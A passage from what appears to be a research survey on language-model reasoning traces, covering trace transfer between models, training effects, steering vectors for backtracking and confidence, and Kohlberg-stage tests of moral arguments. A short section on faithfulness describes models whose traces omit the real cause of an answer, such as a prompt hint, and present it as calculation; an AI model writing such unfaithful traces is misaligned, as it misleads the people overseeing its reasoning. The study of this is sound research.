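Other studies define nodes and arrows differently. *Mapping the Minds of LLMs* (Xiong, Cai and colleagues) connects whole reasoning steps, and *What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues) turns the text into a tree. Some researchers build graphs from a model's internal activity instead of its words. The results are hard to combine because two traces could have the same shape in one kind of graph and different shapes in another.

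Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Molecular Structure of Thought*, compare a long reasoning trace to a molecule held together by three kinds of bond. Deep reasoning corresponds to strong covalent bonds, self-reflection to hydrogen bonds and self-exploration to weak van der Waals forces. They report that these structures come from training on long traces, not from copying keywords such as "wait". They also found that competition between structures impaired training, which suggests that the same three elements can be arranged in more than one workable way. That would count against a single common order. The chemical comparison is only an analogy and doesn't explain why a trace should hold together.

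### Beyond mathematics

Mathematics and grid puzzles have definite answers and steps that a reader can check, which may make traces look more orderly than they would on other problems. In *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, Kargupta, Li and colleagues (2025) compared people and models on several types of problem, using a finer scheme of 28 elements in four groups: properties that valid reasoning should have, ways of controlling one's own thinking, ways of organising information, and operations that transform it. The researchers found differences across problem types and in how the elements combined.

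They also found that the elements predicted correct answers better in people than in models, so steps with the same label may not be equally useful to both. One speculative explanation is that a person who writes "let me check" has usually decided that a check is worth the effort, while a model may write it because its training rewarded traces that contained such sentences. Whatever the reason, if the steps matter less to a model's success, finding them in both models and people is weaker evidence that the two reason alike.

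### Continuing another model's reasoning

If models share a form of reasoning, one should be able to take over a problem that another has half finished. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, tested this by giving reasoning traces from three stronger models to four weaker ones. They divided each trace into ten parts and gave the weaker model the first part, then the first two, and so on. The weaker model had to answer immediately in one condition and could continue reasoning in the other.

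With a complete trace, the receivers almost matched the three stronger models that supplied the traces. The average gap was 0.17 percentage points on AIME, a mathematics competition, 0.46 on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions that require specialist knowledge, and 3.63 on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. Without help, the smallest receiver solved 15.6% of the AIME problems, while the stronger models solved 70 to 84%.

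Much of this success came from copying, which doesn't require models to reach answers in the same way. When receivers had to answer AIME problems immediately, 94.5% of their first correct answers appeared only once the trace contained the answer.

When receivers could continue, however, 88.1% of their first correct answers on AIME came before the answer had appeared in the trace. Cheng and colleagues examined 494 cases in which the receiver had failed without any of the trace but succeeded with a part that didn't reveal the answer. In 235 cases, the useful part was a general approach, such as a suitable equation or division into cases. In 234, it was concrete progress, such as an intermediate result, and the other 25 were mixed or unclear. A language model classified the cases, and the researchers agreed with 42 of the 50 classifications they checked.

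Models can continue one another's unfinished reasoning, even when they come from different developers. This requires a shared written language and enough skill to finish the problem, but not the same procedure. For example, a clerk who adds digit by digit can take over a sum after a colleague has written "27 + 48 = 75" and finish it digit by digit. The study included only transfers from stronger models to weaker ones, so part of the benefit may come from the stronger model having done the hardest step.

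The other two sets of problems show that the results depend heavily on the task. When receivers had to answer immediately on MMLU-Pro, 64.4% of their first correct answers came before the trace had revealed the answer, probably because they could often answer without the trace. On ZebraLogic, the answer has many components, such as who lives in which house. The trace had revealed 82.8% of the components, on average, when receivers that had to answer immediately first got a puzzle right, compared with only 37.7% for receivers that could continue reasoning.

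A stricter test would compare how well a model continues its own trace with how well it continues one from another model of similar ability. If it continued both equally well from every point, switching models would at least not disrupt the reasoning. *Reasoning Relay* (2025) uses a related design, cutting traces at set points and passing them to models from the same family or from other families. It chooses the points by the text's accumulated log-probability, a measure of how probable the text was under the first model, rather than by length alone.

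Such tests need reasoning traces that researchers can read, which many commercial models don't supply. For the three proprietary reasoning models in their sample, Li and colleagues could label only the final responses, which looked much like those of ordinary models. Only 0.7% of the text in o1-mini's responses was labeled Explore. Treating these responses as reasoning traces would lead to the wrong conclusion that the models hardly explore. Berdoz and colleagues left GPT-5 out of their maps for a similar reason.

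Some developers still did not publish their models' full reasoning in October 2026, so most of the evidence about the order of written steps comes from models with published traces. *AgentBaton* (2026), a study of models that hand over unfinished computer tasks, notes that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 expose their full reasoning but GPT-5.6 Sol does not. When GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3 handed a task to a cheaper model, putting the earlier work directly into that model's input usually worked better than leaving it in a log file. Handoffs from GPT-5.6 Sol didn't show the same advantage, possibly because its full reasoning was missing.

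### Whether the text reflects the computation

A trace is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. Suppose a model changes its answer to C because the prompt mentions that an expert favours C. If the trace omits the expert and presents C as the result of a calculation, it is unfaithful, even if its steps are orderly. Two models could therefore write the same steps in the same order because they had learned the same way of presenting an answer, but compute the answer differently.

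Cheng and colleagues do not assume that traces are faithful, and they cite six studies in support of this caution, including two from 2025, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* and *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. As both titles suggest, traces are sometimes unfaithful, though this does not make them useless as evidence. It does make models harder to compare, because an unfaithful trace can look exactly like a faithful one.

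How much a model needs its written steps seems to depend on the problem. When Liu and colleagues cut short the traces of their largest Qwen model, it could often still answer grade-school problems in English. On AIME problems, weaker models that were given another model's trace and had to answer immediately rarely succeeded until the text contained the answer. The two experiments aren't directly comparable, because Liu and colleagues tested a model on its own trace. But the results fit the expectation that writing matters most when a problem is too hard for a model to solve internally.

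The 494 successful continuations show that written steps can contain progress towards an answer, but they don't show that the model that wrote the steps relied on them. A teacher may know the answer at once and still write out a correct derivation that helps a student.

Changing the text is a more direct test. If a model adding 27, 48 and 35 has written "27 + 48 = 75", a researcher can replace 75 with 85 and let it continue. An answer of 120 would show that the model used the written total. An answer of 110 could mean that it noticed and corrected the error, or that it worked out the sum internally and ignored the text, so the researcher would also have to read what it wrote next. *Thought Anchors* (2025), which Li and colleagues describe, applies a related idea to whole traces by measuring how much each sentence affects what follows. A test of this kind could show whether Qwen-3-32B's long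 passages of checking on the grade-school problems ever change an answer.

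## How training produces these steps and what drives them inside the model

Identical reinforcement learning doesn't give every model the same habits. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two base models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, to play Countdown. In this game, the player combines a few given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

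Both models started with similarly low scores. About 30 steps into the 250-step training, Qwen began to write much longer responses and its accuracy climbed, reaching about 60% by the end. Llama reached only about 30%. Gandhi and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to look for four behaviours in the models' responses: verification, backtracking (abandoning an approach that has failed), subgoal setting (breaking the problem into parts) and backward chaining (working back from the target). Qwen's improvement coincided with more verification and backtracking, while Llama showed little of these behaviours throughout training.

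The two models already differed before this training. Qwen-2.5-3B used all four behaviours more than Llama-3.2-3B and even the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, which rarely backtracked. The researchers argue that reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviours that already appear in some successful attempts, so a model that never backtracks can't be rewarded for doing so.

Late in training, Qwen stopped writing remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and just tried one combination after another until it found the right one. A count of labelled episodes would show less checking, although the model presumably still compared each result with the target.

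### Supplying the missing behaviours

To test their explanation, Gandhi and colleagues had Llama imitate example traces before reinforcement learning, a step they call priming. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the traces to display chosen behaviours. Primed this way, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen. Traces with no reasoning, or with placeholder text of the same length as the real examples, left Llama at roughly 30 to 35%, so longer responses alone didn't help. Traces that displayed the behaviours but reached wrong answers worked as well as correct ones.

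The same reward can leave a model with different reasoning behaviours, depending on the ones it starts with. When models were primed with examples of all four behaviours, reinforcement learning increased backtracking and verification, while subgoal setting and backward chaining declined. But when the examples paired backtracking with just one of the declining behaviours, that behaviour persisted.

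Priming used examples from the game itself, so the researchers also tried changing Llama's pretraining data more generally. They examined 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical web text and found that backtracking and verification were rare. They then made two sets of 8.3 million tokens each, one from documents rich in the four behaviours and one from documents with almost none. After further pretraining on the rich set and the usual reinforcement learning, Llama performed about as well as Qwen, but it improved little when the other set was used instead.

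This is unusually direct evidence that training data affects the steps a model writes, because the model, the amount and format of text, and the later training were the same. The result resembles that of the small networks that learned an abstract rule only when their data was varied enough. However, Qwen-2.5-32B had rewritten both sets into a question, a train of thought and an answer. Qwen's general style can't explain the contrast between the sets, but Llama may have learned Qwen's particular way of expressing the behaviours.

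### Ten base models

Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleRL-Zoo*, compared more models on ordinary mathematics. They trained ten base models on about 8,000 problems each, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. None of the models had first been trained to imitate reasoning traces. They then used GPT-4o to count the responses to a set of olympiad problems that contained backtracking, verification, subgoal setting or enumeration (trying cases one by one). The accuracy figures below are averages over several mathematics tests.

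| Base model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change in written behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 5.3% | 18.6% | Low throughout |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6% | 22.0% | Verification and enumeration rose about three to four times |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 11.3% | 29.2% | Verification and enumeration rose about three to four times |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 27.6% | 49.6% | Verification and backtracking rose from almost 0% to about 50% |
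| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 12.1% | 20.9% | Subgoal setting rose about four to five times |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 40.3% | 55.2% | Little change from a high level |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 45.9% | 61.9% | Little change from a high level |

Reinforcement learning can make models from different developers more alike. Mistral-Small-24B, for example, acquired behaviours that the larger Qwen models had from the start. Mistral-7B-v0.1, however, more than tripled its average accuracy without developing these behaviours, and many of its longer responses were incoherent text in a mixture of languages. Most of its gain came from grade-school problems, where its accuracy rose from 21.2% to 75.0%.

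The rise in Mistral-Small-24B could still fit the claim that training only strengthens existing behaviours, because the starting rate was almost 0% rather than exactly 0%. Zeng and colleagues sampled eight attempts per problem, or about 64,000 in one pass through 8,000 problems. A behaviour found in one attempt in a thousand would appear about 64 times, which could be enough for the reward to reinforce it.

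The result for Llama-3.1-8B also suggests another reason why the smaller Llama-3.2-3B failed at Countdown. Zeng and colleagues found that training fails when the problems are too hard for the model, and they matched the difficulty to each model. Countdown may have been too hard for Llama-3.2-3B to earn enough rewards to learn from. Priming would help in that case too, by making the model succeed more often.

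### Training on altered traces

Models can also learn these steps by imitating another model's traces. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) altered such traces to find out which properties matter. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on different versions of 4,618 correct mathematics solutions written by QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model. The table gives average accuracy over four mathematics tests.

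| Traces used for training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 56.7% |
| Unaltered | 66.3% |
| Traces with wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| All keywords such as "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| 67% of steps shuffled | 57.2% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted, leaving the final solution | 49.5% |
| All steps replaced by steps from other traces | 44.5% |

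Random digits corrupt the content of individual steps but leave the steps in order, so a trace still goes from an attempt to a problem to backtracking. Shuffling keeps the wording of every step, but a step may then refer to a result that appears later in the trace. Shuffling removed the whole benefit of training, while moderate errors in content removed less than half of it, so the model must have been learning mainly how one step should follow from another.

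The responses of the model trained on shuffled steps support this. They were long and full of the usual keywords, but over 92% opened with a phrase such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider. They also referred to cases and calculations that didn't exist.

The paper's subtitle, that structure matters and content doesn't, is too strong. When every digit was random, the model became almost useless. With 70% replaced, the remaining digits and the model's existing knowledge of arithmetic were apparently enough. Traces that end in a wrong answer may also contain many sound steps. The small differences in the table are uncertain because one test, AIME 2024, has only 30 problems, and three of them account for about three-quarters of the 3.2-point loss from wrong answers. The loss from shuffling is more certain, since accuracy fell by at least 7 points on every test.

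If one model can learn the order of steps from another, largely regardless of whether the content of those steps is correct, finding the same order in two models doesn't show that each arrived at it independently.

### When turning back helps

The best order of steps also depends on the task. In *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) used programs to generate training traces with a chosen number of wrong turns and recoveries. They trained two Qwen models and Llama-3.2-3B on these traces, then with reinforcement learning.

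On Arc 1D, puzzles that require finding the rule that transforms one row of cells into another, all three models did best when trained on traces with no backtracking (90 to 94% accuracy). On Countdown, they all did best with one backtrack per trace. Qwen2.5-3B scored 69.7% with one and 38.9% with none, while Llama scored 63.0% and 37.6%. On Sudoku, both Qwen models did best with five backtracks and Llama with ten, though the results were erratic. Qwen2.5-3B solved 28.9% of the puzzles after training with five, but none after training with one or ten.

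The two model families therefore mostly benefited from the same amount of backtracking on the same task. Models with different origins could develop similar habits because a problem requires them, provided that their training explores enough alternatives. But these models had also imitated the same traces, so the result can't separate the effect of the task from the effect of the shared traces. The gap between Qwen and Llama on Countdown was small compared with the gap after reinforcement learning alone, which again suggests that their starting habits mattered more than any fixed difference in ability.

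*Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (Wei and Kim, 2026) proves why training on direct solutions can be a poor way to teach backtracking. It represents reasoning as a search through a network of paths, starting at a fork with $W$ branches, only one of which leads to the target. Each branch has $K$ places where $L$ parallel links join the same two points.

A model that has imitated only the shortest correct routes has learned to go forward. When it enters a wrong branch, it has had no practice in returning to the fork. At each of the $K$ places on the way back, it has only about one chance in $L+1$ of continuing to retreat, and otherwise it heads for the dead end again. Reinforcement learning exposes the model to its own failed searches, so it learns to keep retreating. The expected search times grow as

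$$\text{imitation: } WL^K\qquad\text{reinforcement learning: } WK$$

With three branches, three such places and five links, these expressions equal 375 and 9. They describe how the times grow rather than give exact numbers of steps, but the gap between them widens exponentially with $K$.

The proof applies to a predictor far simpler than a language model, and to imitation of perfect solutions. Wei and Kim also show that a second model can learn efficient backtracking by imitating traces from the model that learned it through reinforcement learning. So the important difference may be whether the training material includes failures and recoveries, regardless of which method supplies them. This fits the poor results of the model that Li and colleagues trained only on final solutions.

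### The range of solution paths

Imitation and reinforcement learning can both produce backtracking, but they affect a model's reasoning differently. In *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*, Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2026) compared base models with versions trained with reinforcement learning, imitation (which they call supervised fine-tuning, or SFT) or both. They sampled 256 solutions to each problem and grouped those with similar wording, counting each group as one path. The figures for the 1.5-billion-parameter models on AIME 2024 are averages per problem.

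| Training after the base model | Different correct paths | Different wrong paths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4 | 88.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.3 | 46.1 |
| Imitation | 22.2 | 82.2 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 22.5 | 22.6 |

Reinforcement learning mostly eliminated wrong paths, and imitation added correct ones. The researchers also report that reinforcement learning reduces the number of correct paths. It does when applied directly to the base model, but in this table the number barely changes when reinforcement learning follows imitation. On the next year's AIME problems, reinforcement learning after imitation did reduce the number, from 14.4 to 7.0.

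The increase in correct paths after imitation is hard to interpret because a model that solves a problem more often has more chances to solve it in different ways. Grouping by wording also counts the same procedure as two paths if the model phrases it differently enough. The reduction after reinforcement learning is more convincing because correct paths became fewer even though this training usually makes correct attempts more common.

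Matsutani and colleagues also studied individual steps. They sorted the sentences from all the models into 2,000 clusters by meaning and drew a link whenever a trace moved from one cluster to another. When they ranked the clusters by how often a model used them, use fell roughly exponentially:

$$\log_{10}X(R)=\alpha-\beta R$$

where $X(R)$ is the use of the cluster at rank $R$, $\alpha$ is a constant and $\beta$ is the rate of decline. Reinforcement learning made $\beta$ about 2.5 times as large, and imitation cut it to about a third. If use fell tenfold over 50 ranks in the base model, it would fall tenfold over 20 ranks after reinforcement learning and over 150 after imitation. In other words, reinforcement learning concentrates a model's reasoning on a few common steps, and imitation spreads it over many.

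On a smaller scale, both methods increased the share of loops among groups of four linked clusters. The researchers connect these loops with backtracking and verification. Two models can therefore both tend to return to earlier kinds of step while organising their solutions as a whole quite differently.

The comparison doesn't isolate the training method, because it didn't control for differences in the training data, and the imitating models all learned from DeepSeek-R1. Different models also don't necessarily become more alike when each uses a narrower range of paths, since one could settle on algebra and another on trial and error.

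### Models with a common ancestor

Many of these comparisons, like the study of labelled episodes, involve related models. If a distilled model writes "wait" and checks its work because its teacher did, the resemblance is evidence about distillation, but little evidence about whether separately trained models would develop the same habit.

A standard statistical formula gives an idea of how much evidence such a group provides. If $n$ models have the same average correlation $\rho$ with one another on some trait, then for estimating its average they are worth about

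$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent models. With six models and a correlation of 0.8, this comes to 1.2. The 0.8 is only an illustration, since nobody seems to have measured the correlation for reasoning habits, but it shows how adding more relatives can make a sample larger without making it much more informative.

A model can also learn from other models in less obvious ways. Zeng and colleagues attribute the reflective habits of Qwen2.5 base models to extensive use of synthetic data in pretraining, so even a base model may have learned from text that other models wrote. Web pages can also contain model-written text, which adds to the worked examples that developers already share.

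Differences between related models are easier to interpret than similarities. A common teacher should make models more alike, so any difference that remains needs another explanation. Similarities are more informative when the models were not trained to imitate reasoning traces, as in the comparison of ten base models, though their pretraining text may still overlap. To rule out shared sources more fully, researchers could remove worked solutions and model-written text from two separate collections of text, train a model on each, and then apply the same reinforcement learning to both.

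### A steering vector for backtracking

The studies so far concern what models write. To find out what produces a written step, researchers have looked for internal activity that makes it more or less likely. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, did this for several behaviours in three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. For backtracking, their method works as follows:

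1. The model writes traces for 500 varied tasks, and GPT-4o marks the passages in which it abandons one approach for another.
2. At each layer, the researchers average the model's activity over these passages and the token just before each one, where the model is about to change course.
3. They subtract the average activity over the whole set of traces.
4. They scale the result to the size of the model's typical activity and choose a layer where adding it has a large estimated effect on the next token. They exclude early layers that mostly reflect individual words.

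In symbols, before scaling,

$$u=\frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{i\in D_+}\bar a_i-\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{j\in D}a_j$$

where $D_+$ is the set of traces with backtracking, $\bar a_i$ is the average activity in the marked passages of trace $i$, $D$ is the full set of traces and $a_j$ is the activity in trace $j$. If the activity consisted of only two numbers, averaging (3, 1) during backtracking and (1, 1) overall, the vector would be (2, 0). Adding it to the model's activity on new tasks made backtracking more frequent, and subtracting it made backtracking less frequent.

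This worked in all three models, one built on Llama and two on Qwen. But all three had learned from DeepSeek-R1, so the result is poor evidence that reasoning models in general control backtracking in the same way. The researchers used layer 12 of 32 in the Llama model, but layer 17 of 28 and layer 29 of 48 in the Qwen models, both about 60% of the way through. A student model may learn a behaviour from its teacher but carry it out at a depth that depends on its base model.

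Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, asked how much of this mechanism exists before a model learns to reason at length. They ran traces by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B through both that model and its base model, Llama-3.1-8B. They then calculated a backtracking vector from each model's activity about 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking passages, usually near the start of the preceding sentence.

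The vector from the base model made the distilled model backtrack about as much as the distilled model's own vector did. The two vectors were similar (cosine similarity of about 0.74), but neither made the base model backtrack. The base model therefore contains a signal that the distilled model uses to trigger backtracking, but doesn't use it that way itself.

Using the logit lens, Ward and colleagues found that the base model's vector didn't directly favour backtracking words such as "wait". They suggest that it represents something more abstract. The base model was reading traces written by a reasoning model, so its activity might reflect, for example, that the writer was getting stuck, which a reader can notice without being able to find a better approach.

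The researchers measured backtracking mainly by how often "wait" and "hmm" appeared. They checked this measure against human and model judges and considered it acceptable, but Zeng and colleagues found that keywords are only a weak indicator of such behaviours. Li and colleagues found that removing keywords from training traces reduced accuracy only slightly, so the useful step can occur without the words. Adding random noise to the distilled model's activity also increased its use of "wait", though much less than the vector did.

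Ward and colleagues call their result an existence proof. They studied one pair of models. The signal was present in much of the text, often without any backtracking nearby, and backtracking also occurred without the signal. They suspect that this signal is one of several that work together.

### Confidence and the decision to stop

One possible signal is the model's confidence in its answer. *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened each time a model proposed an answer that it could have accepted as final. The study covers three 32-billion-parameter models: Olmo 3 Think, Qwen 3 and a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

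In 84 to 89% of traces, the models proposed only one distinct answer, but they repeated it about five to nine times on average. Qwen 3 proposed only one answer in 89.3% of traces and repeated it 6.0 times on average. Much of its checking therefore confirms an answer it has already reached, at least across the five sets of problems in this study. Such checks could still prevent an occasional error.

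After each proposal, the researchers had the model complete a sentence that rated its confidence from 0 to 9. They averaged the model's activity separately for high and low ratings, then subtracted one average from the other to get a confidence direction. For comparison, they made a commitment direction from the difference in activity between final and earlier proposals.

Adding the confidence direction made the model less likely to continue with a word such as "wait" or "but" (by 22 percentage points in Qwen 3), and subtracting it made such words more likely (by 42 points). The commitment direction had about the same effect but hardly changed the model's confidence ratings. The two directions were almost unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.028. Confidence seems to influence whether the model continues, while the commitment direction probably acts closer to the choice of the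 next word. The logit lens supports this. In Olmo, the confidence direction corresponded to words such as "flawless" and "questionable", and the commitment direction to words such as "However" and the marker that ends the reasoning.

The effect also held over longer stretches of text. When the researchers kept adding the confidence direction after an early proposal, the models wrote 1,323 fewer tokens and made 4.18 fewer proposals on average, with little loss of accuracy. When they subtracted it, the models wrote 2,511 more tokens and made 4.75 more proposals. But when they added it from the beginning of a trace, Olmo's accuracy on AIME 2026 fell from 80.8% to 75.8%, perhaps because the model became too confident while it was still choosing an approach.

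The same intervention had similar effects in all three models, which is one sign of a shared procedure, although the models aren't fully independent because two of them are based on Qwen models. When the researchers observed the models without intervening, they found a difference. The strength of the confidence signal correlated with whether the model stopped at a proposal in Olmo (0.49) and Qwen 3 (0.64), but not in the distilled model (0.00). Cheng and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning, which Olmo and Qwen 3 had undergone, might strengthen this link. If so, a distilled model could write much the same sequence of steps as its teacher but stop for different reasons.

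The distilled model's result is also a reason for caution about steering in general. The researchers acknowledge that adding a direction can change a behaviour even if the model doesn't normally use that direction to control it. They also found traces in which a model gave up and accepted an answer without expressing confidence in it.

The signal Ward and colleagues found in the base model may be a form of low confidence, but the two studies used different models and methods. A direct test would be to calculate a confidence direction in a base model and add it to the reasoning model trained from that base model.

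### Learning when and learning how

The base-model signal is part of the evidence for the wider claim that further training mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) states this claim most fully and tests it by trying to rebuild a reasoning model from its base model. The base model generates the text, steering vectors taken from it induce different kinds of reasoning, and the reasoning model supplies the rules for when to use them. If this combination performs nearly as well as the reasoning model, most of what further training added must have been knowing when to use each kind of reasoning.

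The method recovered very different amounts of performance for models trained by reinforcement learning and for distilled models, and the paper concludes that the two kinds of training teach fundamentally different things. Its title therefore doesn't describe all reasoning models equally well. Recovered performance also measures only the model's answers, which the rebuilt model could reach by different steps from the reasoning model's.

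The small amount of training that some models need further supports the claim. Li and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 16.7% to 56.7% with 17,000 traces from DeepSeek-R1. They got similar gains by training only added parameters amounting to less than 5% of the model's size. On olympiad problems, the trained model did about as well as the best of 2 to 16 attempts by the original, so the original could already solve many of them. So little training seems unlikely to have taught the model much new mathematics.

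Repeated attempts are a common way to measure such hidden ability. If a model has probability $p$ of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in $k$ attempts is

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p=0.02$, this is 2% for one attempt but 92% for 128. Matsutani and colleagues describe an earlier study by Yue and colleagues (2025) in which base models eventually overtook their reinforcement-trained versions as $k$ grew. This suggests that training made existing solutions more likely without adding new ones. But Zeng and colleagues found that Mistral-Small-24B, after reinforcement training, stayed 13 to 30 points ahead of its base model up to 128 attempts. The curves might still cross at larger $k$, but results at very large $k$ are hard to interpret because guesses can succeed by chance. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing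 would succeed about 12% of the time in 128 attempts.

Sudoku is a difficult case for the claim. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct solved none of the puzzles at first, made no progress with reinforcement learning alone, and began to succeed only after imitating a program's solutions. The model may already have been able to tell whether a number fits in a cell, but it had to learn how to search from those solutions. The base Llama's failure to backtrack under steering raises the same difficulty, because something in the distilled model must have changed for the signal to have its effect.

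The distinction between when and how is also less clear than the title suggests, because knowing when to use each operation is part of knowing the procedure. A clerk who can add single digits and carry, but doesn't know to start with the units, hasn't yet learned to add long numbers. If a form of reasoning includes the order of its steps, a training method that teaches only when to use each step can still give a model a new form of reasoning.

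Two reasoning models could therefore have learned different parts of their procedures from different sources. Similar reinforcement learning, or a shared teacher model, might lead both to check a result before accepting it, while their separate pretraining leaves them with different ways of doing the check. That difference would not show up in a comparison of only the order of their written steps, and comparing only their base models would miss the checking that both learned later.

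## Whether models' moral arguments show fixed stages

Most of the evidence about written steps comes from mathematics and logic puzzles, whose answers a reader can check. Moral dilemmas usually lack such answers, so researchers have to study the arguments themselves. The best-known theory of such arguments comes from the American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, whom Snarey and Samuelson (2021) call the person most often identified as a founder of moral psychology. He claimed that the form of moral deliberation stays the same whatever the dilemma is about.

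### Kohlberg's six stages

In *Theories of Development*, Crain (1985) traces the theory of moral stages to Kohlberg's interviews with children and adolescents, which led to his 1958 doctoral dissertation. Kohlberg sorted people's answers by the reasons they gave, regardless of what they decided.

| Level | Stage | What settles the question |
|---|---|---|
| Preconventional | 1 | Obedience and punishment |
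| Preconventional | 2 | Self-interest and exchange |
| Conventional | 3 | What other people expect |
| Conventional | 4 | Law, duty and social order |
| Postconventional | 5 | Rights and the social contract |
| Postconventional | 6 | Universal ethical principles |

In Kohlberg's most famous dilemma, a man called Heinz can save his dying wife only by stealing a drug he can't afford. People at different stages can reach the same verdict. One person might say Heinz should steal the drug because he needs his wife and she would do the same for him, which is a Stage 2 reason. Another might say he should steal it because a life matters more than property, and that he would owe a stranger the same, which is a Stage 6 reason. A single stage can also support opposite verdicts, since someone at Stage 4 might say the theft is wrong because it is against the law, or that Heinz must steal the drug because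 it is his duty as a husband.

Kohlberg held that people go through the stages one at a time and in a fixed order, though some never reach the last. He also held that each stage is a "structured whole", so someone at Stage 4 argues from law and duty whether the question is about stealing, promises or punishment. But a stage is defined by the kind of consideration that settles the question, not by the steps of the reasoning, so two people at Stage 5 could weigh the same rights in quite different ways.

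Critics in psychology objected that Kohlberg's theory puts justice above other values, such as caring, and that its stages overlap too much to be separate. Some also argued that people mostly decide by intuition and find reasons afterwards. *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach to Morality Research* (Rest, Narvaez and colleagues, 2000) keeps Kohlberg's core assumptions but revises the theory in response to such criticisms. It replaces stages with schemas, general ways of understanding a moral problem. A person can use several schemas at once, and whether all cultures share them is a question for research.

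### How researchers assign a stage to a model

The Defining Issues Test presents a dilemma with a list of statements, each written to express the thinking of a particular stage. The respondent ranks the four most important. *Probing the Moral Development of Large Language Models through Defining Issues Test* (2023) applies the test's usual score to models:

$$P=10\sum_{r=1}^{4}(5-r)\,x_r$$

where $x_r$ is 1 if the statement ranked $r$ belongs to Stage 5 or 6, and 0 otherwise. A model that puts such statements first and third scores $10\times(4+2)=60$. Random ranking would average 30.56 over the dilemmas in that study, so a score of 30 shows no preference for principled reasons. *Do Moral Judgment and Reasoning Capability of LLMs Change with Language?* (2024) adds separate scores for personal interest (Stages 2 and 3) and maintaining norms (Stage 4), which allows for a mixture.

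*Potential Benefits of Employing Large Language Models in Research in Moral Education* (2023), an early study, reports that ChatGPT's moral reasoning on a short form of the test was possibly comparable to that of undergraduates, but describes this evidence as rudimentary.

The test doesn't require respondents to produce an argument. Narvaez and Bock (2002), in *Moral Schemas and Tacit Judgement*, defend this for people because the test can detect moral understanding they can't yet put into words, whereas Kohlberg's interviews measured the most they could express. This defence may not apply to language models, which could choose a statement because it resembles ethical writing or because their training text included material about the test.

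The other method is to let a model write freely and have a second model assign a stage to its argument. This measures an argument the model produced, but the second model may respond to words such as "dignity" and "universal rights" regardless of how well the argument uses them. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, point out that using models to judge moral competence is circular, because researchers would need to know that the judging model was morally competent, which is what they are trying to find out about models.

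### Thirteen models on six dilemmas

In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) used model judges to score 13 models from several developers on six moral dilemmas: Heinz, the trolley problem, an overcrowded lifeboat, a doctor deciding whether to tell the truth, stolen food and a broken promise. The models answered each dilemma three times under three kinds of prompt: a plain question, a request to reason step by step, and a request to answer as a moral philosopher.

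The judges placed 86% of the answers at Stages 5 and 6 and 10% at Stage 4. The researchers give typical adult figures of about 20% at Stages 5 and 6 and 50% at Stage 4. Across dilemmas, the average stage ranged from 5.28 for the stolen food to 5.61 for the trolley problem. Across prompts, it ranged from 5.20 for the plain question to 5.61 for the moral philosopher, but the difference between prompts was not statistically significant.

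Scores varied more between models than between dilemmas. Average scores ranged from 5.00 for Qwen3-32B to 6.00 for Qwen3-235B Thinking, and larger models tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.52. The type of training had no significant effect overall, although reasoning models scored higher than ordinary ones among the largest models.

Kasat and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the language of mature moral argument without the reasoning it normally expresses, which they call "moral ventriloquism". They attribute this to alignment training, the further training that makes a model's answers acceptable to people. Their main evidence is that the stages hardly vary between dilemmas and that some models' arguments don't fit their choices.

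The scores are somewhat uncertain. The three judges' averages were close (5.35, 5.42 and 5.47), but judges can have the same average and still disagree about every answer. The researchers did not check the judges against human ratings. One breakdown in the paper shows Stage 4 answers from only two models, at about 11% each, which would make these answers less than 2% of the total rather than 10%.

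### Measuring consistency

For consistency across dilemmas, Kasat and colleagues report an intraclass correlation above 0.90 for every model, and say that human values are typically well below 0.60. In the version that their appendix describes, the statistic is roughly

$$\text{ICC}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{models}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{models}}+\sigma^2_{\text{residual}}}$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{models}}$ is the variance between the models' typical stages, and $\sigma^2_{\text{residual}}$ is the variance left after allowing for differences between models and between dilemmas.

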